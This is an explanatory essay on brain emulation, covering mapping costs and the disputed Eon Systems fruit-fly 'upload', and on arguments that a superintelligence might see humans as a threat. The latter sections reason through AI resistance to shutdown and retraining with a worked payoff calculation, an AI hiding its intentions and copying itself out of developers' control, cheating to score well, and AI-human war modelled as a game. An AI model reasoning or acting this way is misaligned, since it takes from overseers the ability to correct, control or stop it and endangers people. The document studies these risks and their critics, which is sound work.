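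Zanichelli and colleagues say that a brain emulation must, at a minimum, include at least 95% of the neurons, an accurate connectome and different types of cell, and work at the speed of individual spikes. They do not list learning as a requirement, though Schons does. A human emulation that could not learn might hold a short conversation but could not remember it the next day.

### Data, money and people

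*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of a longer report, concludes that the main obstacle to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. For example, a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of normal speed. But its makers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

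Brains with fewer than a million neurons are much easier to emulate. According to the summary, emulations of insects or small fish could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimates three to eight years for the fruit fly and the zebrafish larva. The two estimates aren't independent, because one of the report's five authors works at the institute. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a few large grants could change the field's pace.

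Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The summary sets the threshold for an affordable connectome at $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Dividing each budget by the number of neurons in that brain gives the price per neuron that researchers would have to reach.

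| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Budget | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Affordable price per neuron | $14.29 | $1.16 |
| Total cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |

Mammal brains are harder to map than this table suggests, because their neurons are larger and have more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. If PATHFINDER's eightyfold saving held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $12.50 per neuron, just within the budget, leaving only $125 million for everything else. For a human brain, the cost per neuron would have to fall by more than another factor of ten. The summary's trend line reaches about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would be enough, but it is based mostly on worms, flies and fish and may not hold for humans.

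These prices cover only wiring. Schons optimistically guesses that a working emulation would cost about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s, if someone first succeeds with a smaller animal. He says costs could be ten times higher and a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten the work as much as people expect, because chemical reactions limit how fast tissue can be prepared, and an error at any stage can spoil the later ones.

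### Did Eon Systems upload a fruit fly?

On 8 March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced that the company had copied a fruit fly into a computer. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, next to a picture of a flickering brain.

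Two days later, Eon Systems explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined parts that other groups had published. The wiring came from FlyWire, a map of an adult fly's brain with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, who now works for Eon, and his colleagues had published the brain model in 2024. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints.

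The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust collects on the fly, for example, the program activates touch neurons in the antennae. Activity then spreads through the brain model to a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands to the body. The program treats activity in these neurons as an instruction to groom, and a separate controller, already trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. Activity in other descending neurons is treated as an instruction to walk forward or turn. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon uses only a few to control the body, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects it. The company admitted that the activity in the visual system was "somewhat decorative", because it had little influence on what the fly did.

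Andregg did not explain the 91%, but it matches a figure from the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions, mostly about which neurons respond to a taste or trigger a movement, and 91% agreed with experiments on real flies. In a post excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". This appears to refer to one experiment in that paper, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis.

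| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types caused the movement, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 84%. These are good results for such a simple model, but they come from a brain without a body, and they don't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a living one.

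The strongest criticism, made in Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), is that the controllers can already make the body walk and groom, so even random signals from the brain model could produce fly-like behavior. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, also objects that the fly's surroundings offered only one sensible action at a time, so a viewer can't tell whether the brain model selected grooming or dust triggered the grooming routine.

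Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington demonstrated a similar problem by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that this "digital sphinx" walked after training by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a simulated fly's ability to walk is poor evidence that the simulation reproduces a fly's brain. It doesn't prove that a worm's brain would have worked in Eon's system, because Brunton's team trained an extra network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements.

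The wiring does matter in Shiu's original model. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. Eon could have run a similar test on its embodied fly by shuffling the wiring and checking whether the fly's behaviour changed.

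Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long supported preserving brains for future uploading, also rejected the claim. He argued that researchers still don't know the electrical and molecular properties of each type of neuron and synapse in the fly, and that measuring them will take years, possibly decades. He wrote that in a real upload, more than 100,000 neurons would have to behave as they do in a living fly during the same activity. Carboncopies sets a similar test and also asks whether an upload carries the memories of a particular animal. Eon's fly could not carry such memories, since its parts came from several animals and the model cannot form long-term memories.

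Andregg stood by the claim when a reporter raised the criticism. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he conceded that the fly isn't a perfect replica but said he doesn't see uploading as "a binary concept". Shiu told The Transmitter that he might prefer to call the fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". By Andregg's looser standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, and the new work mainly gave it a body. That was useful engineering, but it did little to bring a copy of a mammal's brain closer.

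### From a human copy to superintelligence

An emulation of an ordinary person would start with ordinary abilities. If it ran ten times faster than a brain, it could do ten years of thinking in one. Its owners could also train it as a mathematician for several years and then make a thousand copies. Speed and copying would increase the amount of human-level thought. Editing the emulation, perhaps by adding neurons or changing how readily its synapses adapt, might let it have thoughts that no human could have, and its owners could test each change on a spare copy.

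Andregg expects uploads to keep up with AI because transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But an emulation's speed also depends on how quickly thousands of chips can exchange signals. A detailed simulation advances in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. To run at N times normal speed, each step has to take no longer than

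100 / N microseconds

That leaves 20 microseconds at five times normal speed and 1 microsecond at a hundred times. A message needs roughly 1 microsecond to cross the network, so at a hundred times normal speed there is no time left for calculation. A 2026 assessment of emulation as a tool for AI safety therefore puts the limit with current technology at about five times normal speed. It estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 H100-class chips, costing $40,000 an hour in total.

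The same assessment expects the equivalent of about 100 million such chips to exist worldwide by the end of 2027. If all of them were used for emulations, they could run 5,000. At five times normal speed, those emulations would do 25,000 years of thinking in a year. That is well short of DeepMind's strict definition of superintelligence, which involves a team of experts doing at least 100,000 years of work. Running a million copies, as in Byrnes's example, would take 20 billion chips at normal speed, 200 times the expected supply.

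Emulations could require much less computation if developers trained a smaller neural network to reproduce what the detailed model does. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to match a brain's abilities is hundreds of times lower than the amount needed to simulate its biology, so the reduction may be large. But the smaller network would strictly be a simulation rather than an emulation, and it might produce the same next sentence as a person without developing over the years as that person would.

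### Would an uploaded person be aligned?

Andregg argues that uploads offer a safer future than opaque AI systems because a good upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". The copy would have human values from the start, so developers would not have to describe them or train a machine to adopt them.

This argument only works for a faithful copy of a particular person, but Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, with data combined from many brains. Small errors could also matter a great deal, since modest doses of a drug can change a person's mood, judgement and character, and an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be permanently different in a similar way. Editing is also risky, because a change large enough to make someone superintelligent could easily alter their values. Even a perfect copy would be a human being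 with unprecedented power, whose values other people might not share.

Schons took up the subject because he hoped emulation would help align AI. He writes that he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on what emulations could do for medicine and neuroscience.

### The argument that emulation research does harm

Some critics accept that a complete human emulation could be very good for the world, but oppose the research because of what researchers would learn along the way. Long before anyone could copy a whole person, neuroscientists would be able to reproduce parts of the brain, perhaps including the way its neurons learn. AI companies could use that knowledge immediately, without copying the rest of the person. They would probably build brain-like AGI that lacks the human values that were supposed to make emulation safe.

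The critics argue that a copy of the brain's wiring, made without studying how the brain learns, would stay accurate for seconds or minutes and be about as useful as an LLM. A useful emulation has to learn, so its makers would have to discover how the brain learns, which is also what the builders of brain-like AGI want to know. Using machine learning to fill gaps in their data would add ability without making the system more human. The critics also point to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

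So far neuroscience has contributed little to the leading AI systems, which seems to count against this argument. The critics reply that brain research hasn't advanced far enough yet, and that the danger would come when emulation was nearly complete. The 2026 assessment estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would make advanced AI arrive only about a day sooner. That figure is very rough, but it is consistent with how small the field is, since the companies building LLMs spend thousands of times as much.

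Some emulation research may also be safer than the rest. Byrnes, who fears brain-like AGI more than most, argued in 2023 that mapping connectomes looks good for AI safety. A connectome includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the drives behind human kindness originate, and it doesn't by itself reveal how synapses change. On his theory, detailed studies of how the cortex learns are more dangerous. If LLMs reach superintelligence first, neither kind of research will have much effect on when it arrives.

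### Could emulation arrive in time?

Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and its co-founder Wissner-Gross expects people to start moving their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Hayworth thinks human uploading is many decades away, perhaps centuries. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s falls between these, but it is still near the end of Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for superintelligence, and well after the dates that most people who expect LLMs to reach superintelligence predict.

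The 2026 assessment concludes that human emulation will almost certainly come after AGI, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within 10. AGI could then speed up the work by automating the proofreading and designing better experiments, but it could do little to speed up the physical steps. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, researchers would want to test the whole process on a mouse first, and scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. The assessment's most optimistic estimate is that emulation would arrive six months after AGI, though more than a year is more likely. By then AI would do most intellectual work for far less than the $40,000 an hour that an emulation would cost.

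Emulations could still matter if governments halted AI development soon after AGI and kept the halt in place until the first human copies were ready. Those copies might then help decide how to proceed, since people would have more reason to trust them than AI systems. The assessment gives about a 1% chance that the world both agrees on such a halt and finds emulations useful during it.

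## Why a superintelligence might treat humans as a threat

People would have some idea of what a faithful copy of a human mind wanted, but less idea of what a superintelligence wanted if its goals came from training. Those goals could lead it to harm people even if it wasn't hostile to them.

### Three reasons to harm people

An AI might harm people because they threaten its goals. For example, it might kill its programmers to avoid being shut down. It might also harm people because they are in its way, such as by flooding a town to build a reservoir. Or it might be indifferent to people and want what they use, so that it covers the world's farmland with solar panels and lets them starve. A credible promise never to switch the AI off might protect the programmers, but it wouldn't help the people who needed the farmland.

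Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases much of his case on an AI's indifference to people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI could burn the Earth's plants and animals for energy, and that if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He also argues that people would be a threat to the AI because they could build another superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them for ever.

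One commenter objects that Soares puts no numbers on this. The commenter estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, because keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by only about a month. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would then be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on causes such as preserving the environment. The commenter still gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, but thinks war between AIs, or the struggle for control itself, is a more likely cause than indifference.

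Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people. He thinks that giving an AI even a little concern would be almost as hard as solving alignment completely. If the AI has some slight concern for people, the commenter's estimate weakens the argument from indifference. It weakens the argument from threat much less, because an AI that could still lose to people has far more than a trillionth of its resources at stake.

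### Instrumental convergence

A superintelligence might treat humans as a threat because they can switch it off, change its goals by retraining it, or build a rival. Suppose its goal is to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century. If people switch it off, it will prove no more. If they retrain it to design medicines, the new version won't try to prove theorems. If they build a rival, the rival may take computers that the first AI needs. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent all three, even if it has no fear of death or other drives that evolution gave animals. If the surest way to prevent them is to take power away from people, it has a reason to do that too.

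Much the same reasoning applies to other goals, a claim called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, as did Bostrom in 2014. Bostrom listed the shared aims as staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gaining resources. He combined the claim with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is "existential catastrophe".

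Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simple case shows the idea. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Give the four states different rewards in a random order. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is the better choice in three-quarters of the possible orders. If staying on gives access to k final states, the proportion is

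k / (k + 1)

which is 99% when k is 99. The theorem extends this kind of counting to larger networks of states and actions. Roughly, if one choice leaves open everything that another does and more besides, most reward functions favour it, provided that the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, and an agent that knows which state it is in and always acts optimally. It also counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, though developers don't choose reward functions that way, and a trained system may pursue something other than its reward. "Power" here means roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. An agent that walks into the room with the most doors may be seeking power in Turner's sense, but the theorem doesn't show that it would hurt anyone to get there.

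### What philosophers dispute

Gallow asks how much follows from rationality alone. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices she is more likely to make. He finds that Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction weakly at best.

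Gallow also objects to the inference that if something would be useful to have, it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first.

Some people reply that such pursuits would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can know the downsides for Sia without knowing her desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because the chance of failure also matters and depends on ability as well as desire.

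A better reply is that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. Companies want systems that can run a business for years, and over that time money, computers and staying switched on help with almost any plan. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Steven Byrnes traces instrumental convergence to preferences about the distant future, since power gained early then has time to become useful. He thinks an AI without such preferences would achieve little, and that a less careful company would overtake its makers. Competition between countries could have the same effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China would lead both to neglect safety. Gallow is right that the threat argument needs a premise about which goals AIs will have, but commercial demand makes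 that premise plausible.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, raises a narrower objection by denying that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but a planner that decides today whether to allow retraining tomorrow will judge the results by the goal it has today, and by that standard retraining usually looks bad.

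Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the conclusion that superintelligence is dangerous. Appealing to expected value avoids this difficulty, but only for agents that actually choose by calculating it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *Philosophy of AI*, are sympathetic to another doubt, that an AI might want some power without wanting enough of it to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without wiping out its neighbours.

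### When resisting shutdown pays

A small calculation shows when an agent would do better to resist. Measure everything by the AI's own goal. Let V be the value of carrying on, A the value of accepting shutdown, F the value of resisting and failing, C the cost of resisting, and p the chance that resistance succeeds. Resisting is better if

pV + (1 − p)F − C > A

Suppose carrying on is worth 100. If the AI accepts shutdown, its replacement will achieve 20 of that. If it resists and fails, people will abandon the project, which is worth 0. Resisting costs 5. With a 30% chance of success, the AI expects 30 − 5 = 25 from resisting, which is more than 20, so it resists. With a 20% chance it expects only 15, so it accepts. The break-even chance is

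(A + C − F) / (V − F)

or 25% in this case. The other numbers can move it a long way. In the table, V is always 100 and C is always 5.

| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of resisting and failing | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement achieves a fifth of the goal | 20 | 0 | 25% |
| Replacement ignores the goal | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Replacement shares most of the goal | 80 | 0 | 85% |
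| People would punish resistance by working against the goal | 20 | −100 | 62.5% |
| The task is almost finished | 96 | 96 | Never worth it |

An AI that expects to lose everything by accepting shutdown has reason to resist even if its chance of winning is slim. An AI with a short task has almost no reason to resist. Designers could also try to make an AI value obeying a shutdown order for its own sake. If that raised the value of accepting shutdown above 95, the AI would never resist, however strong it became.

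Without such a safeguard, a change in an AI's ability can reverse its choice even if its goal stays the same. In the table's top row, an AI accepts shutdown when its chance of success is 1% or 24%, but resists when it is 26%. Developers who had tested only the weaker versions would have seen them all accept shutdown.

### How correction breaks down

Byrnes thinks the makers of brain-like AGI could fall into this trap. Today, researchers who build agents with reinforcement learning train a system and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for quite a while.

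Correcting an AI's misbehavior stops working once the AI plans well enough to treat its programmers as one more possible obstacle. Byrnes compares this kind of planning to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. The AI might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself to computers that its developers don't control. Until AI could plan this well, demonstrations would keep improving and profits growing, even if nobody had made progress on alignment.

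For this to happen, the AI must want something its developers didn't intend. Byrnes explains why he expects that in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026). An AI that can found and run an innovative company must be able to find the right actions among countless useless ones. He thinks only two methods work in practice. The AI can imitate people, which he considers the main source of LLMs' abilities and the reason they aren't ruthless, or it can search for whatever actions bring about the future it wants, as reinforcement learning and planning do.

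A powerful search also finds the loopholes in an objective. If the objective is to make a person happy, drugging them by force might score well. If the developers penalise lying, the AI may learn only to avoid getting caught. People also learn from rewards and make plans, but Byrnes believes the social instincts in their steering subsystem restrain them. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would restrain an AI in the same way.

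Byrnes expects LLMs either to keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or to become better at searching for results and so become ruthless by default. The proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that LLMs have moved some way towards search, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. A commenter objects that such an LLM might keep the human-like goals it learned by imitation. Byrnes thinks the influence of imitation would fade over centuries of independent discovery. But that doesn't settle how an LLM would behave in its first years as a superintelligence. Experiments with existing models provide more direct evidence on this than either argument.

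### The conflict as a game

The shutdown calculation treats people's behaviour as fixed, but people would also try to anticipate what the AI will do. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the situation as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other side. Attacks by humans include switching the AIs off, retraining them or controlling them completely, while an attack by AIs is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each cell of the payoff table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' payoff second.

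| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people don't attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever people do, and the same is true for people. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

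The outcome depends on the payoffs, which assume that the winner gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. For example, if defences were so good that attacking a peaceful opponent gained less than 3,000, neither side would have a reason to break the peace.

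They also think current law encourages conflict. Companies own their AIs and may delete them at will. A company gets the benefit of replacing a disobedient system, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. Threatening to punish the AI would add little deterrence, because it already expects people to switch it off.

A legal right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. In the model, people would still make the AIs work for them, and the right would only transfer some of the gains to the AIs. The AIs need a payoff above 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and people need one above 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, there is enough for both sides, but if it is worth 3,999, no division satisfies both. The AIs would also have reason to suspect that people would later take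 the right away.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. Such trade makes both sides richer, and it consists of small deals that courts can enforce. With the payoffs in the table above, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000 to make peace worth more than a successful surprise attack. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack too, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade could therefore make peace stable, but each side would first have to trust the other to keep the peace.

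The proposal applies mainly to AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but might lose a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task. An AI that is a thousand times better than people at research but only twice as good at inspecting machinery gains by leaving the inspections to people. Soares would answer that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car. Even if people had work to offer, keeping them alive might cost more than the work was worth, and a sufficiently capable AI could turn the materials that make up a person into a better trading partner. Contract rights therefore look more useful in the early years of AGI than against a mature superintelligence.

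### Why a deal might fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses a theory of bargaining from political science to ask why they might not reach one. If the AI has a chance p of winning all the disputed resources, and war destroys a fraction d of them, the share it can expect from fighting is

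p(1 − d)

With p at 50% and d at 20%, each side expects 40% from war. Both sides would do better with any agreement that gives each more than 40%.

That agreement disappears if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and therefore demands at least 64% of the resources. People think the AI has only a 30% chance and demand at least 56% for themselves. The demands add up to 120%, so no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, no war of this kind has happened before, and either side might bluff.

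A rapid change in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, war destroys 20% of the resources, and the winner of a war this year keeps the rest for both years. If people fight now, they can expect 72% of each year's resources, or 1.44 years' worth in total. If they wait, they can get at most everything this year and 28% next year, or 1.28. People therefore do better to attack now, and an AI that can work this out has a reason to strike first. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 50%, people could get as much as 1.6 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. The sudden takeoff that Byrnes predicts would therefore be more likely to lead to war than a gradual one. An off-switch raises a similar problem, because an AI that accepts one is weaker in every later negotiation.

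Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes stop at a river or a coastline, or spare each other's civilians. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

To prevent war, he suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and restricting AIs that improve other AIs. He would also encourage trade, and considers giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or a place in democratic politics. Land and property would give AIs more to lose in a war, but they could also use these resources to fight. Slower growth avoids this drawback but would be difficult to achieve, since companies already use AI to develop better AI.

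Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful AI would no more negotiate with people than people do with ants. Such an AI would have little to fear from people except that they might build a rival. An AI is therefore probably most likely to attack people because it sees them as a threat during takeoff, when either side could still win.

### Would an AI need people to keep the power on?

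People run the power stations, mines and chip factories that an AI depends on, so an AI that killed everyone might soon stop running. Byrnes accepts something like this for LLMs. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026), he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that LLMs couldn't wipe out humans and run the world by themselves, which he found a little reassuring.

He doesn't think brain-like AGI would have the same weakness. In his view, billions of brain-like AGIs could build a whole economy as people did, so they wouldn't need people to run their power stations.

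This reply is more convincing about knowledge than about labour. Knowing how to run a mine doesn't provide the machines to do it, and AI is still weak at physical work in unfamiliar surroundings. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a new superintelligence to need people at first. The Spectator adds that the superintelligence might have to manipulate those people.

An AI that needs human labour has a reason to delay acting against humans, but the conflict remains. When deciding whether to resist shutdown, it would stand to lose a great deal if resisting meant killing the workforce. That loss would shrink as companies automated mines, factories and power stations, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Waiting would be risky, because the AI's developers might replace it or discover its plans. But it might be able to seize control without waiting, by keeping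 people alive and making them work.

### Which steps depend on a brain-like design

People can switch off, retrain or replace any AI they still control, whatever its design. The shutdown calculation and the game also apply to any AI that has goals for the future, can predict what people will do, and has some chance of winning, however it works inside.

The design matters more for where those goals come from. A brain-like AGI would use reinforcement learning and planning from the start, so it would probably develop the long-term goals that the argument depends on. An LLM learns first from human writing, which makes its goals harder to predict from theory. The more its developers use reinforcement learning to train it to complete long projects, the more Byrnes's argument applies to it.

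Continual learning makes correction harder, because a brain-like AGI would keep changing after its developers had tested and released it. Byrnes compares its early training to a childhood. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but the child often settles into different habits once grown and living far away. Developers could pause the AGI regularly to inspect what it had learned, but they might then lose to a competitor that did not pause its own. An LLM that kept learning in use would pose the same problem.

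## Why greater intelligence might not bring hostility

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, an AI wouldn't need fear or ambition to resist being shut down. Some scientists suspect that people find this argument convincing mainly because they expect a more intelligent machine to act like humans, who often use their intelligence to gain power over one another.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

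Anthony Zador, a leading advocate of NeuroAI, and Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that greater intelligence might not make AI hostile. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals got theirs from natural selection, which built the urge to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence evolved because it served that urge, as horns and claws did, but it doesn't make an animal want to fight any more than horns do. No AI has had to survive and breed, so its designers can choose how to use its intelligence.

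Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other clever animals that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Male orangutans also sometimes fight over females, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

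The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. They are weaker evidence about self-preservation, because every animal in the comparison has a survival instinct. Nobody can observe whether an intelligent animal without one would protect itself for some other reason.

An AI might also acquire motives without natural selection. An LLM learns from the writing of people who fear death, and it might copy that fear. Training is also a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever scores well. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that are motivated to score highly and increasingly cheat to do so. If so, models already have a motive their designers didn't choose, though not a drive to dominate.

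The psychologist Steven Pinker blames the fear of hostile AI on a confused idea of intelligence. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he objects to treating intelligence as a magic potion that grants any wish and that some creatures have more of than others. He says people then add a "will to power", Friedrich Nietzsche's phrase, and imagine a machine that wants to rule the world and can. Elsewhere in the book, he argues that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to understand its instructions. If people asked it to maintain the water level behind a dam, it would know that they didn't want it to flood a town.

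A superintelligent AI would probably know what people meant by their instructions. But a tax lawyer can understand exactly what a law was meant to achieve and still use a loophole in it, because the client pays for a lower bill. Pinker's argument is a reason to think disasters from simple misunderstanding are less likely, but it doesn't show that an AI would care what people meant.

### The neocortex as a map

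Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to neuroscience, bases a similar argument on anatomy. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he compares the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, to a map, which can help a traveller reach a place but has no goals of its own. Drives such as hunger and fear come from older parts of the brain.

Suppose a person is hungry. The hunger comes from older parts of the brain, and the neocortex remembers two places that had food in the past. The route to one follows a river, and the route to the other crosses a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the older parts associate tigers with danger, so the person avoids the second route. If engineers copied only the neocortex, the resulting AI would know both routes but wouldn't feel hunger or fear.

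The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, is building an open-source system called Monty on these principles. Hawkins thinks the neocortex consists of many thousands of small columns, each of which learns its own models of objects. In place of columns, Monty has learning modules, each of which receives signals from a sensor that moves over an object like a fingertip. The module stores what the sensor detects and where on the object it detects it. The modules then vote on what the object is. If two objects are still possible, Monty can move the sensor to a spot where they differ. So even a system built to model objects has a goal of sorts, but the goal lasts only until the system has identified the object.

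Hawkins accepts that many useful machines will need motives, such as construction robots sent to work on Mars. But he expects designers to add safeguards, much as carmakers add automatic brakes that override the driver. He thinks a machine could pursue a harmful goal without being stopped only under two unlikely conditions. It would have to obey its first instruction and ignore all later ones, which no designer would want, and control so much of the world that nobody could intervene.

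### What makes a system act

Hawkins's work first interested Steven Byrnes in the idea that neuroscience could lead to AGI, and Byrnes accepts most of this picture. He divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, a more careful version of Hawkins's division between the neocortex and the older brain. Yet he thinks that a machine modelled on the neocortex could cause human extinction. The Mars robots, like the hungry person, need something to judge their plans, and a programmer will have to write theirs.

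Byrnes shows how much depends on this part with an example in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and Atari games without a copy of the rules. It learns to predict how much reward its moves will bring, and it searches for the moves that promise most. If the reward were always 0, Byrnes says, MuZero would produce random outputs for ever. The prediction error from temporal-difference learning shows why. With r = 0, it becomes

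δ = γV(s′) − V(s)

If every value also starts at 0, every error is 0, so the program never learns to rate one situation above another. MuZero's calculations are more complex, but the result is the same.

Byrnes argues that good motives don't appear by themselves, since a MuZero without rewards "won't start fighting for justice". But it won't start fighting for power either, as Zador, LeCun and Hawkins would predict.

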